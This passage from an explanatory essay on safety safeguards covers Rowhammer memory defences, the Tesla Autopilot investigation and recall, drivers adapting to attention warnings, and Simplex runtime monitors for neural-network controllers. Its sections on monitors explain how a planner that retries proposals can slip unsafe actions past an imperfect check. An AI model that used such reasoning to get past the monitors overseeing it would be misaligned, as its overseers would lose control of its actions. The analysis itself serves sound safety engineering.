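Conventional reliability testing is a poor guide to this kind of risk because an attacker needs to find a dangerous access pattern only once, even if a million hours of ordinary use can show that it rarely occurs by accident.

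### Random refreshing

In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues proposed a safeguard called probabilistic adjacent row activation (PARA). Each time the controller closes a row, it has a small probability of refreshing a neighbouring row. The more often a program activates a row, the more chances the controller has to refresh its neighbours, so PARA works without counting activations or trying to recognise an attack.

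Suppose the controller refreshes one of the two neighbours after 1 activation in 1,000, choosing between them at random. A given neighbour then has a probability of 0.0005 of being refreshed each time. The chance that it escapes *N* activations in a row is

(1 − 0.0005)^*N*

The result depends heavily on the threshold:

- If the chip can withstand 50,000 activations, the chance is 0.9995^50,000, or about 1.4 in 100 billion.
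- If it can withstand only 5,000, the chance is 0.9995^5,000, or about 8 percent.

When the component became ten times weaker, the chance of failure rose by a factor of about 6 billion, even though the safeguard had not changed or broken.

Even the first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying. A year contains about 490 million refresh intervals of 64 milliseconds, so an attacker who makes one attempt in each has about a 0.7 percent chance of causing at least one error over the year.

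The second figure is somewhat too pessimistic for DDR5, whose thresholds apply to two rows at once. If an attacker activates the rows on both sides of a victim row 5,000 times each, the controller has 10,000 opportunities to refresh the victim, and the chance that it never does falls to about 0.7 percent. But those 10,000 activations take less than half a millisecond, so an attacker could make about 60 attempts in each 32-millisecond refresh interval.

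Engineers can restore the protection by refreshing more often. Raising the refresh probability from 0.0005 to 0.005 brings the chance that 5,000 activations trigger no refresh back to about 1.3 in 100 billion. Taneja and Qureshi set the probability to 20 divided by the per-row threshold, so for a threshold of 3,000, the controller would refresh both neighbours after 1 activation in 150 on average.

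The rule is designed so that a memory bank under continuous attack would fail about once in 10,000 years. But a large server processor can have 768 banks, and if all of them were under attack, the system would fail about once in 13 years.

The extra refreshes also take time. In 2014, Kim, Daly and colleagues estimated an average slowdown of 0.2 percent. In 2020, Kim, Patel and colleagues simulated PARA on chips with a threshold of 4,800 and found an average performance loss of 8 percent. The two teams used different simulations, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the increase is consistent with the arithmetic. At a threshold of 128, even the method that worked best on weaker chips reduced performance by 80 percent.

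Newer designs are more efficient. For a threshold of 3,000, Taneja and Qureshi calculate that random refreshing would take 28 percent of a constantly busy bank's capacity if the controller carried out each refresh immediately. The controller can reduce the loss to 3.5 percent by delaying refreshes so that several banks can share them.

The controller also has to identify which rows are neighbours. Manufacturers usually keep the physical layout confidential, which was an obstacle in 2014. DDR5 avoids this problem with a command in which the controller specifies the activated row and the chip refreshes the neighbours itself.

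### Counting every activation

A more direct solution is to give every row its own counter. Kim, Daly and colleagues rejected this as too expensive for systems with millions of rows, but Microsoft researchers later found a cheaper place to put the counters. Saroiu's *Six Years of Rowhammer* describes their design, Panopticon, which needs no hardware changes outside the memory chip.

*PRACtical* (2025) names Panopticon as the inspiration for per-row activation counting (PRAC), which the standards body JEDEC added to the DDR5 standard in April 2024. It works in four steps:

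1. Each row has extra cells that store a count of its activations.
2. The chip adds one to the count each time the row is used.
3. If the count passes a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller.
4. The controller pauses normal traffic while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows.

The limit has to allow for activity on both sides of a victim row, because two rows might each be just below the limit while the row between them is exposed to their combined effect. *PVAC* (2026) proposes counting the disturbances to each victim row instead.

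Unlike a tracker, PRAC slows the memory substantially even when nobody is attacking, because the chip has to read, increase and rewrite a counter each time it closes a row. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025) reports that closing a row takes an extra 20 nanoseconds, although shorter times for other steps partly offset this. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), PRAC increases the delay by 42 percent when a program needs a different row from the one already open.

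Taneja and Qureshi report an average slowdown of 8.4 percent, and *Loaded Dice* cites earlier work that found about 10 percent. Designers can avoid much of this slowdown by keeping the counters in a separate part of the chip, but *CnC-PRAC* (2025) reports that doing so can increase energy use by more than 10 percent.

In 2026, PRAC was still optional in DDR5. Google writes that current DDR5 systems lack it, but that upcoming versions of DDR5 and LPDDR6, the next low-power type, are to support it. *Loaded Dice* suggests that it may become mandatory in DDR6. Modules already in use cannot gain PRAC, because its counters cannot be added to a finished chip.

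### What the guarantee depends on

TRR protects against the patterns its designers anticipated, while per-row counting protects against any pattern, as long as a row's neighbours can withstand the number of activations the limit allows. Random refreshing also works for any pattern if the attacker cannot predict the random choices, though it has a small, calculable chance of failure.

This makes the second kind of safeguard much easier to defend in a safety case. Engineers need to know how much disturbance a row can take, but they don't have to predict new methods of attack. The steel box around the 787 battery had a similar advantage.

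The guarantee still depends on a correct description of the defect. It fails if some rows are weaker than the measured threshold or if the disturbance reaches further than expected. In DDR3 and DDR4 chips, Kim, Patel and colleagues found bit flips only in rows right next to an activated one. In the newest LPDDR4 chips, they found flips up to five rows away, which a safeguard that refreshes only the nearest neighbours would miss.

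The number of activations may be the wrong thing to count. *ScaleDisturb* (2026) describes a related effect, RowPress, in which keeping a row open for a long time disturbs its neighbours, so the count could stay low while the damage continued. Taneja and Qureshi leave RowPress out of their analysis because the controller can deal with it separately by limiting how long a row stays open.

Combining two sound safeguards can also break the guarantee. The memory controller in Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 server processor has a defence that uses a small tracker for normal traffic and switches to random refreshing when the tracker is overloaded. It does not slow normal use and works with existing DDR5 modules.

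Taneja and Qureshi argue that the switch creates a weakness. Each method is safe if a row's neighbours are undisturbed when that method takes over, but they may already be partly disturbed. The researchers had to estimate Microsoft's settings, which are not public, and did not try an attack on a real system. They propose that both methods share one allowance. With a threshold of 3,000 activations, a row could use up to 2,500 under the first method. Only 500 would then remain, so the controller would refresh the row's neighbours six times as often as usual during the changeover.

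## Tesla Autopilot: the driver as the safeguard

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but it sometimes fails to respond to an obstacle ahead. Tesla relies on the driver to watch the road and take over when that happens. In April 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation that had linked Autopilot to 467 crashes and 14 deaths. The agency concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. By then, Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings and checks on drivers, but it left the driving system in place.

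### Errors that nobody can list

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front, with Autosteer, which follows the lane. Tesla classes it as Level 2 automation, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver constantly supervises.

Autopilot uses neural networks, which are learned components, to recognise lanes and vehicles. A trained network consists of millions of numbers, and a reviewer cannot read them to find out which scenes it will misjudge, the way they could check a written rule for missing cases.

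Engineers therefore look for errors by testing, but they cannot test every scene. Suppose a road scene has 20 features, such as the light, the road surface and the angle of a parked lorry, and each has only five possible values. That makes 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations. Similar scenes usually produce similar results, so engineers can skip most of them, but they can't be sure the ones they skip are safe.

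A driver can compensate for these errors without knowing in advance what they will be, much as the steel box around the 787 battery worked even though engineers didn't know what caused the battery to fail. But unlike the box, which was always in place, a driver isn't always paying attention.

### What the crash investigation found

NHTSA began investigating in August 2021 after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of these, for example because another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

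| Type of crash | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | The Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to |
| Loss of grip | 145 | The car left a wet or slippery road |
| Accidental override | 111 | The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, and the car left the road |

All 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA could assess, which killed 14 people, were in the frontal group. The true number may be higher, because NHTSA lacked the data to assess another 131 crashes, four of them fatal.

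NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the evidence about the drivers. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact:

| Time visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's checks on their attention.

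These figures cover only crashes and leave out drivers who looked up and braked in time, so they don't measure how often drivers fail to take over. But the crashes show that Tesla's checks could pass a driver who was not watching the road.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it, partly through its name, but did little to monitor them. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and Autosteer then switched off, whereas rival systems paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving.

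The same design made taking over hazardous, because a driver could switch off Autosteer without noticing while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 override crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

### A recall that strengthened the warnings

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. Owners did not have to visit a garage, because Tesla sent the changes as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five parts:

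| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer was off | An optional setting that makes a steering override cancel the cruise control too, so the car slows noticeably |
| Autopilot worked away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls there |
| Some drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they switched it on | More monitoring just after activation |
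| Others stopped paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on the car's cabin camera |
| Alerts were hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models |

None of these changes made Autopilot better at detecting obstacles. Most of them are warnings or procedures, the two least effective approaches in the military order of precedence. Tesla missed a chance to use a stronger approach when it chose to check drivers more strictly away from highways instead of preventing Autopilot from working there.

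Tesla separately released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. These dealt with the driving itself, and NHTSA asked why Tesla had not included them in the recall.

### Crashes after the recall

NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry on the day it closed the investigation. By early May 2024, it had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update: nine frontal, six from loss of grip and five after an accidental override.

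The update had therefore not eliminated any of the three types of crash. It is harder to tell whether it had made them rarer. In the last year of the original investigation, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types, or about 17 a month. The later count of 20 in just under five months is only about four a month, but it was preliminary, and not every car had the update from the start. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage driven with and without the update, which is necessary for a fair comparison.

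When the agency tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The setting meant to prevent confusion about Autosteer was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had shown the changes would improve safety.

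By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether the update worked. Digital Trends' timeline, which runs to October 2026, lists the opening of the follow-up inquiry two and a half years earlier but no outcome.

Crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a marked freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. FSD is separate from Autopilot and more capable, but it also requires the driver to watch the road.

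Federal crash records often lack the information needed to answer that question. After a fatal crash in New Jersey in August 2026, Tesla confirmed that Autopilot or FSD had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. But the driver might have taken over before the impact, and Tesla withheld its description of the crash as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash*. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described similar gaps in the records.

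### Tesla's position and its crash rates

Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla agreed to add warnings but did not agree that poor driver monitoring had led to the crashes. In its recall notice, Tesla said the controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, so designers have to plan for it. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a 2019 Autopilot crash. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, and a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

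Tesla also cites its crash rates in defence of Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.29 million miles without it. The reported rate was about five and a half times higher without Autopilot, but much of the difference could be because drivers use such systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

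Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety, and that cars crash once per 5 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. These figures and the shares of driving below are invented:

- With Autopilot, 90 percent of miles are on motorways: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 crashes per million miles.
- Without it, 25 percent are: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8 crashes per million miles.

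Autopilot would appear almost three times as safe even if it made no difference to safety. Drivers may also switch it off in bad weather or heavy traffic, which would improve its figures further.

NHTSA points out that Tesla usually counts only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police, so comparing Tesla's figures with all such crashes would make its cars look more than five times safer than they are. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, for instance when the impact damages the car's antenna.

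The crash rates do not show whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous. Even a fair comparison would measure the car and driver together, so it could not show how reliably drivers correct the system's errors.

### A month of attention warnings

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, worked with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how drivers respond to the warnings over time. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports on 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month while cameras recorded the driver and the road.

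These cars monitored the driver's attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected too little force, the central screen showed an icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, the car sounded tones, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first, silent stage. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

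| Estimated warnings per 1,000 miles | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| Escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 | −64% |

Drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel during and around first-stage warnings rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. By the end, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a warning stopped. Some used a knee to nudge the wheel.

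These drivers learned to get past the safeguard without trying to, unlike the attackers who set out to defeat the trackers in memory chips. Harmless behaviour could also trigger the warning. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the system to detect. The warning also drew drivers' eyes from the road to the central screen. While it was on, the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 to 56 percent.

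The study had only 14 participants, 12 of them men, and all were new to both the car and Autopilot. The researchers examined behaviour around warnings, not over whole trips, and could not determine how the changes in behaviour affected crashes. Tesla has since made a cabin camera its main way of monitoring drivers. The results are still good evidence that drivers adapt to a safeguard within weeks, in both helpful and harmful ways. Mueller and colleagues concluded that escalating warnings change behaviour and that the lockouts deterred prolonged inattention.

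The effect does not seem limited to Tesla. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a parallel study of 29 Volvo drivers, who ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than off. Drivers with the most recent software were distracted more than 30 percent of the time while using it.

### Reaction time at 70 miles per hour

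At 70 mph, a car travels 31.3 metres every second. Suppose a lorry has stopped in the car's lane on a dry road, Autopilot does not react, and the driver can brake hard enough to slow the car by 7 metres per second every second.

- Braking distance: 31.3² / (2 × 7) = 70 metres.
- Distance covered during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds: 31.3 × 1.5 = 47 metres.
- Total: 117 metres, which the car would cover in 3.7 seconds at its original speed.

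An attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds therefore needs to see the lorry at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach it. A distracted driver needs longer. In the IIHS study, drivers with their hands off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after a warning appeared. That was a response to an icon, not to a lorry, so suppose that looking up, understanding the scene and starting to brake takes four seconds in all:

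| Lorry visible for | Driver reacts in 1.5 seconds | Driver reacts in 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 5 seconds | Stops in time | Hits it at 52 mph |
| 3 seconds | Hits it at 40 mph | Hits it at 70 mph |
| 2 seconds | Hits it at 62 mph | Hits it at 70 mph |

This suggests that an attentive driver could have stopped in the 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. In the eight where it was visible for less than two seconds, braking could only have reduced the force of the impact, though swerving might have helped. The estimate is rough because the cars were not all travelling at 70 mph towards something stationary.

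Four seconds is also optimistic for a driver who has not noticed the lorry. Autopilot's attention warnings respond to the driver's behaviour, so an obstacle the software misses does not trigger one. In the cars IIHS studied, the first stage of the warning was silent and could last about 15 seconds before a tone sounded, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 470 metres.

### When a driver is a real safeguard

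A driver can compensate for a failure only if they notice it in time and know what to do. A driver who is watching the road can see a lorry across it in time and knows to brake. Better driver monitoring should therefore help with frontal crashes, which include all the deaths NHTSA attributed to Autopilot. But even an attentive driver has to decide whether the software has detected the lorry. Autopilot usually brakes for traffic, so the driver may wait to see whether it will, and lose the seconds needed to stop.

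Loss of grip is different because a driver can see that the road is wet but cannot see the moment when the tyres will lose their hold. NHTSA found that the car generally left its lane almost immediately in these crashes, so a reminder to pay attention is of little use. Slowing down beforehand would help, as would an operating limit that kept Autopilot off in such conditions. Failures that leave a person no time to act need a limit like this or an automatic monitor.

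Regulators can accept a sudden failure that drivers cannot foresee and nobody can prevent if its consequences are mild enough. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

The driver and the system can also fail from a common cause. Low sun can dazzle the driver and the road-facing cameras at the same moment. If the driver then puts on sunglasses, the check on the driver could weaken too. Tesla's manual says the cabin camera does not monitor a driver whose sunglasses hide their eyes. In March 2026, NHTSA moved an investigation of FSD in poor visibility to a more advanced stage, covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) planned to examine how well the cars detect that their cameras cannot see properly and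 how they warn the driver.

Improving the driving system can weaken the safeguard too, because drivers have less reason to watch a car that rarely makes mistakes. To use invented figures, suppose a system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and drivers fail to correct 1 error in 1,000. That gives one crash in 10 million miles. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer but drivers relax and miss 1 in 50, there is a crash every 5 million miles, twice as many as before. In this example, the better system reduces crashes only if drivers miss fewer than 1 in 100 of its errors.

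## Learned controllers supervised by a verified monitor

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they can't verify, such as a neural network, if they can verify the simple program that monitors it and the fallback that takes over. Supervision therefore doesn't depend on a person who can look away, such as a Tesla driver using Autopilot. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed the architecture with three colleagues in 1998 and developed it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

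### Why engineers verify the monitor and not the network

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance. The learned controller runs the system most of the time because it performs best. The fallback can be much simpler, and in a car it might only brake. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover.

In aviation, for example, engineers want this arrangement because the usual methods of checking airborne software do not work for neural networks. Cofer (2020) explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that developers have to show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They trace the code back to the requirements, and then check that their tests have exercised all of it, since untested code might do something unintended. Cofer (2023) pointed out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that no individual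 weight or line of code in a neural network corresponds to a requirement, and that tests can easily exercise all the code without revealing unintended behaviour. Simplex leaves any such behaviour in the network but stops it from endangering the aircraft.

An industry standard for unmanned aircraft, first published in 2017, applies the same idea, and *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes its revision. Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback to the level of assurance that the learned controller's job would have required. They must also check that, in each condition in which they plan to use the controller, such as across its range of speeds, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or forbid operation in that condition.

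### When the monitor has to switch

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards an obstacle that the learned controller has failed to detect. The fallback can slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, and the brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the monitor triggers the fallback.

- Distance covered during the delay: 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres.
- Braking distance: 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres.
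- Total: 43.3 metres.

The monitor must therefore switch while the obstacle is at least 43.3 metres away. If it switches at 40 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 mph.

The switching distance must also allow for sensor error and the time between readings. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 2 metres, the monitor has to switch at a reading of 45.3 metres. With two readings a second, the car can be just outside the limit at one reading and 10 metres closer at the next, which raises the switching distance to 55.3 metres.

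The calculation also assumes a dry road. On a slippery road where the car can slow by only 4 metres per second every second, it needs 60 metres to stop. A monitor that still switched at 43.3 metres would follow its rule exactly and let the car hit the obstacle at 26 mph.

A very large switching distance would make the car brake for many obstacles that the learned controller was about to avoid. Designers can also use the rule to set a speed limit. If the monitor's sensor reliably detects obstacles only within 30 metres, the car must not exceed 16.2 metres per second (36 mph). If designers want to return control to the learned controller once the danger has passed, they have to keep the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

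### A neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft

Cofer's team at the avionics company Collins Aerospace demonstrated the approach on aircraft taxiing. The US military research agency DARPA supported the project, and the team built the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Collins Aerospace. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and the steering followed its estimate. The aircraft had to stay on the pavement and avoid stopping on the runway unnecessarily.

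The engineers added four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocity to estimate the distance from the centre line | First choice |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | When neither of the others is available |
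| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data | Helps the aircraft resume after slowing or stopping |

A selector chose the position estimate with the highest confidence, and another program then ordered the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down is useful because it gives the network time to correct its estimate and the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty, and because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

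To produce failures, the engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the runs that Cofer presented, the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The monitors measured where the aircraft was, so they did not need to detect that the lighting was the problem. A few chosen runs cannot show how often the system would miss a real danger or stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

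The four monitors were also not fully independent. The vision monitor corrected the GPS position, and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate of the other two, so an error could pass from one to the next. Glare could affect both the vision monitor and the network.

Cofer asked whether engineers can always define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. Taxiing is a favourable case because the monitor only has to check the aircraft's distance from the centre line, which GPS can measure without a camera, and the aircraft can stop as a fallback.

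An aircraft in flight can't stop, so for a later demonstration of collision avoidance, described by Cofer in 2023, engineers paired a neural-network planner with a backup planner. The monitoring system predicted the path of the other aircraft and compared it with the path its own aircraft would take under each plan. This makes monitoring much harder, because it depends on predicting what another pilot will do.

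### Letting the monitor use the network's outputs

A cautious monitor can make a system almost useless. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, used LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, to detect obstacles that a car's neural network had missed. Its designers could prove that the detector would find any obstacle taller than a certain minimum, which increased with distance, and they used this result to derive a safe maximum speed. But the detector had no information about lanes, so the car also stopped for objects beside its path.

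The network did have lane information. Safety standards bar a monitor from using such unverified outputs, because an error in the network could then disable the check on it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper that Sha co-wrote, worked out when the monitor could use them anyway. The answer depends on how the output relates to the function that the monitor supervises, which here is obstacle detection:

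- Independent outputs are allowed. Lane detection neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it.
- Upstream outputs are forbidden. If an earlier processing step feeds both obstacle detection and the monitor, one fault can corrupt both, which makes it a common cause.
- Downstream outputs are excluded for now, because they would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

The proof compares what happens when different parts fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads to an unsafe plan, and *f*₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault. Let *f*₃ be the probability that a lane-detection fault corrupts the monitor. If only obstacle detection fails, the monitor prevents the danger whether or not it uses lane information. If both functions fail, the designs differ:

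| Design | Probability of an unsafe plan if both fail | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.5, *f*₃ = 0.5 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.6 |
| Monitor without lane information | *f*₁ | 0.2 |
| Monitor with lane information | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.4 |

Using lane information therefore makes the car less safe when both functions fail. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this but exclude the case from the guarantee, because the original design did not guarantee safety when lane detection was wrong.

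That is formally correct, but "independent" here describes only how data flows, not whether the two functions fail at different times. Both process the same sensor data, and in the experiments one trained driving model produced both outputs. Low sun could make both fail at once, much as hard inputs made Knight and Leveson's separately written programs fail together. The proof does not establish how often this would happen, and that frequency determines how much safety the design loses.

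The researchers tested the design in simulation, in daylight and without traffic. They made the car miss a stationary obstacle by replaying controls recorded on a clear road, and ran each case ten times:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
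| Monitor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

When an obstacle was in the next lane, the monitor with lane information usually released the throttle instead of braking hard. By the 3/*T* rule, ten runs without a collision exclude only collision rates above about 0.3 per run. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions that the sensors work, lane detection is correct, and obstacles are stationary or moving away.

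Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor send feedback to the planning software. If a plan would break a limit, the monitor reports which one and requests another plan instead of braking at once. In a separate simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way. Requesting another plan does not compromise safety because the proof assumes that the check never accepts an unsafe plan.

### Why repeated tries weaken a check

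Many checks make mistakes. For example, a monitor that uses a second trained model to score each proposed action will sometimes accept an unsafe one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a September 2026 preprint by Wan, Xie and colleagues, examines what happens when a planner can keep proposing actions until the check accepts one.

Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe actions, every proposal is unsafe, and the check's errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of *k* proposals is

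1 − 0.95^*k*

This gives 0.05 for one try, 0.40 for 10 and 0.92 for 50. Planners routinely generate many options or try again after a rejection, so repeated tries can occur even if nothing in the planner is meant to defeat the check.

This probability depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. It stays at 0.05 for any number of proposals if the check makes the same mistake on each one, but if the mistakes never coincide, it rises to 0.5 after ten proposals and 1 after 20. Checks that use the same sensor readings probably share some errors, so 0.40 may be too high for many real systems, but a designer who knows only the 5 percent figure cannot rule it out.

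A stricter check is one solution. If the check wrongly accepts only 0.5 percent of unsafe actions and the planner gets at most ten tries, the chance that it accepts an unsafe action cannot exceed 5 percent. However, something has to enforce the limit on tries, and a stricter check usually rejects more safe actions too.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor work out which actions are safe before it considers any proposal:

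1. The monitor estimates the range of states the system could be in.
2. It finds the actions that would be safe in every one of those states.
3. It lets the planner carry out an action from this set, and switches to the fallback if the planner proposes anything else.

Take the car from earlier, still travelling at 20 metres per second. The monitor estimates that the obstacle is between 50 and 60 metres away, and it will check again in half a second. An action is safe if the car could still stop afterwards, so the monitor has to test each action against the shortest distance, 50 metres:

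| Action for the next 0.5 seconds | Distance left | Distance then needed to stop | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 40.0 m | 43.3 m | No |
| Slow by 1 m/s² | 40.1 m | 41.4 m | No |
| Slow by 2 m/s² | 40.3 m | 39.6 m | Yes |

Holding speed would be safe if the obstacle were 60 metres away, but the monitor's estimated range includes 50 metres. If the true distance is within that range, every action in the set is safe, however many the planner tries. If the estimate is wrong, the set may contain an unsafe action, but trying more actions doesn't make that more likely.

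Wan and colleagues prove that, with the worst possible planner, the chance that the system carries out an unsafe action equals the chance that the set contains one. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the planner without repeating the safety argument. A bad planner triggers the fallback more often but does not weaken the guarantee.

The estimate has to be reliable for the whole journey. A monitor that checks twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so if each estimated range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the true state, about seven will miss it every hour. The ranges for different measurements also have to be correct at the same time. If a monitor uses 13 measurements and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being within its range, all 13 are within range only 51 percent of the time. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a single range that covers all the measurements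 throughout the journey, followed by a deterministic check, which leaves all the statistical risk in the estimate.

Their analysis also shows a drawback of Synergistic Simplex. A learned component's errors can affect safety if it can add actions to the safe set, but not if it can only remove them. Lane information adds actions because it lets the car drive past obstacles it would otherwise stop for. Engineers who retrain the lane detector may therefore have to reopen the safety case.

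### Situations the monitor cannot tell apart

Sometimes no check can reliably distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one. Suppose a sensor detects a shape on the road that could be a plastic bag or a concrete block. Driving on is safe only if it is a bag. If bags and blocks produce identical readings, the monitor must permit driving on equally often for both. A monitor that permits it for at most 1 percent of blocks will therefore also stop the car for at least 99 percent of bags.

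Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

*a* + *b* + *d* ≥ 1

Here *a* is the limit on the probability of permitting an unsafe action in the dangerous situation, and *b* is the limit on the probability of refusing the same action where it is safe. *d* measures how different the readings are in the two situations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With *a* at 0.01, a better sensor that raises *d* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the smallest possible *b* from 0.99 to 0.49. More computing power or a cleverer rule cannot reduce *b* below that minimum.

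Engineers can still operate such a system safely. They can fence the road to keep concrete blocks off it, or have the car do something that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down, as the taxiing aircraft did when its position was uncertain. The monitor can also switch to the fallback. Each option costs money or reduces performance, and a regulator who tolerates some risk may allow other options. The result is a mathematical proof, so it doesn't show how often such pairs of situations arise for real monitors.

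### Four conditions for relying on a monitor

The first condition is a safety limit that instruments can measure, such as a maximum distance from a runway's centre line. There is usually no comparable measurement of harm for text written by a language model.

The fallback has to work from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. Braking to a stop is adequate on an empty road, but stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. If the fallback shares a part with the learned controller, such as a steering motor, a fault in that part can make both fail.

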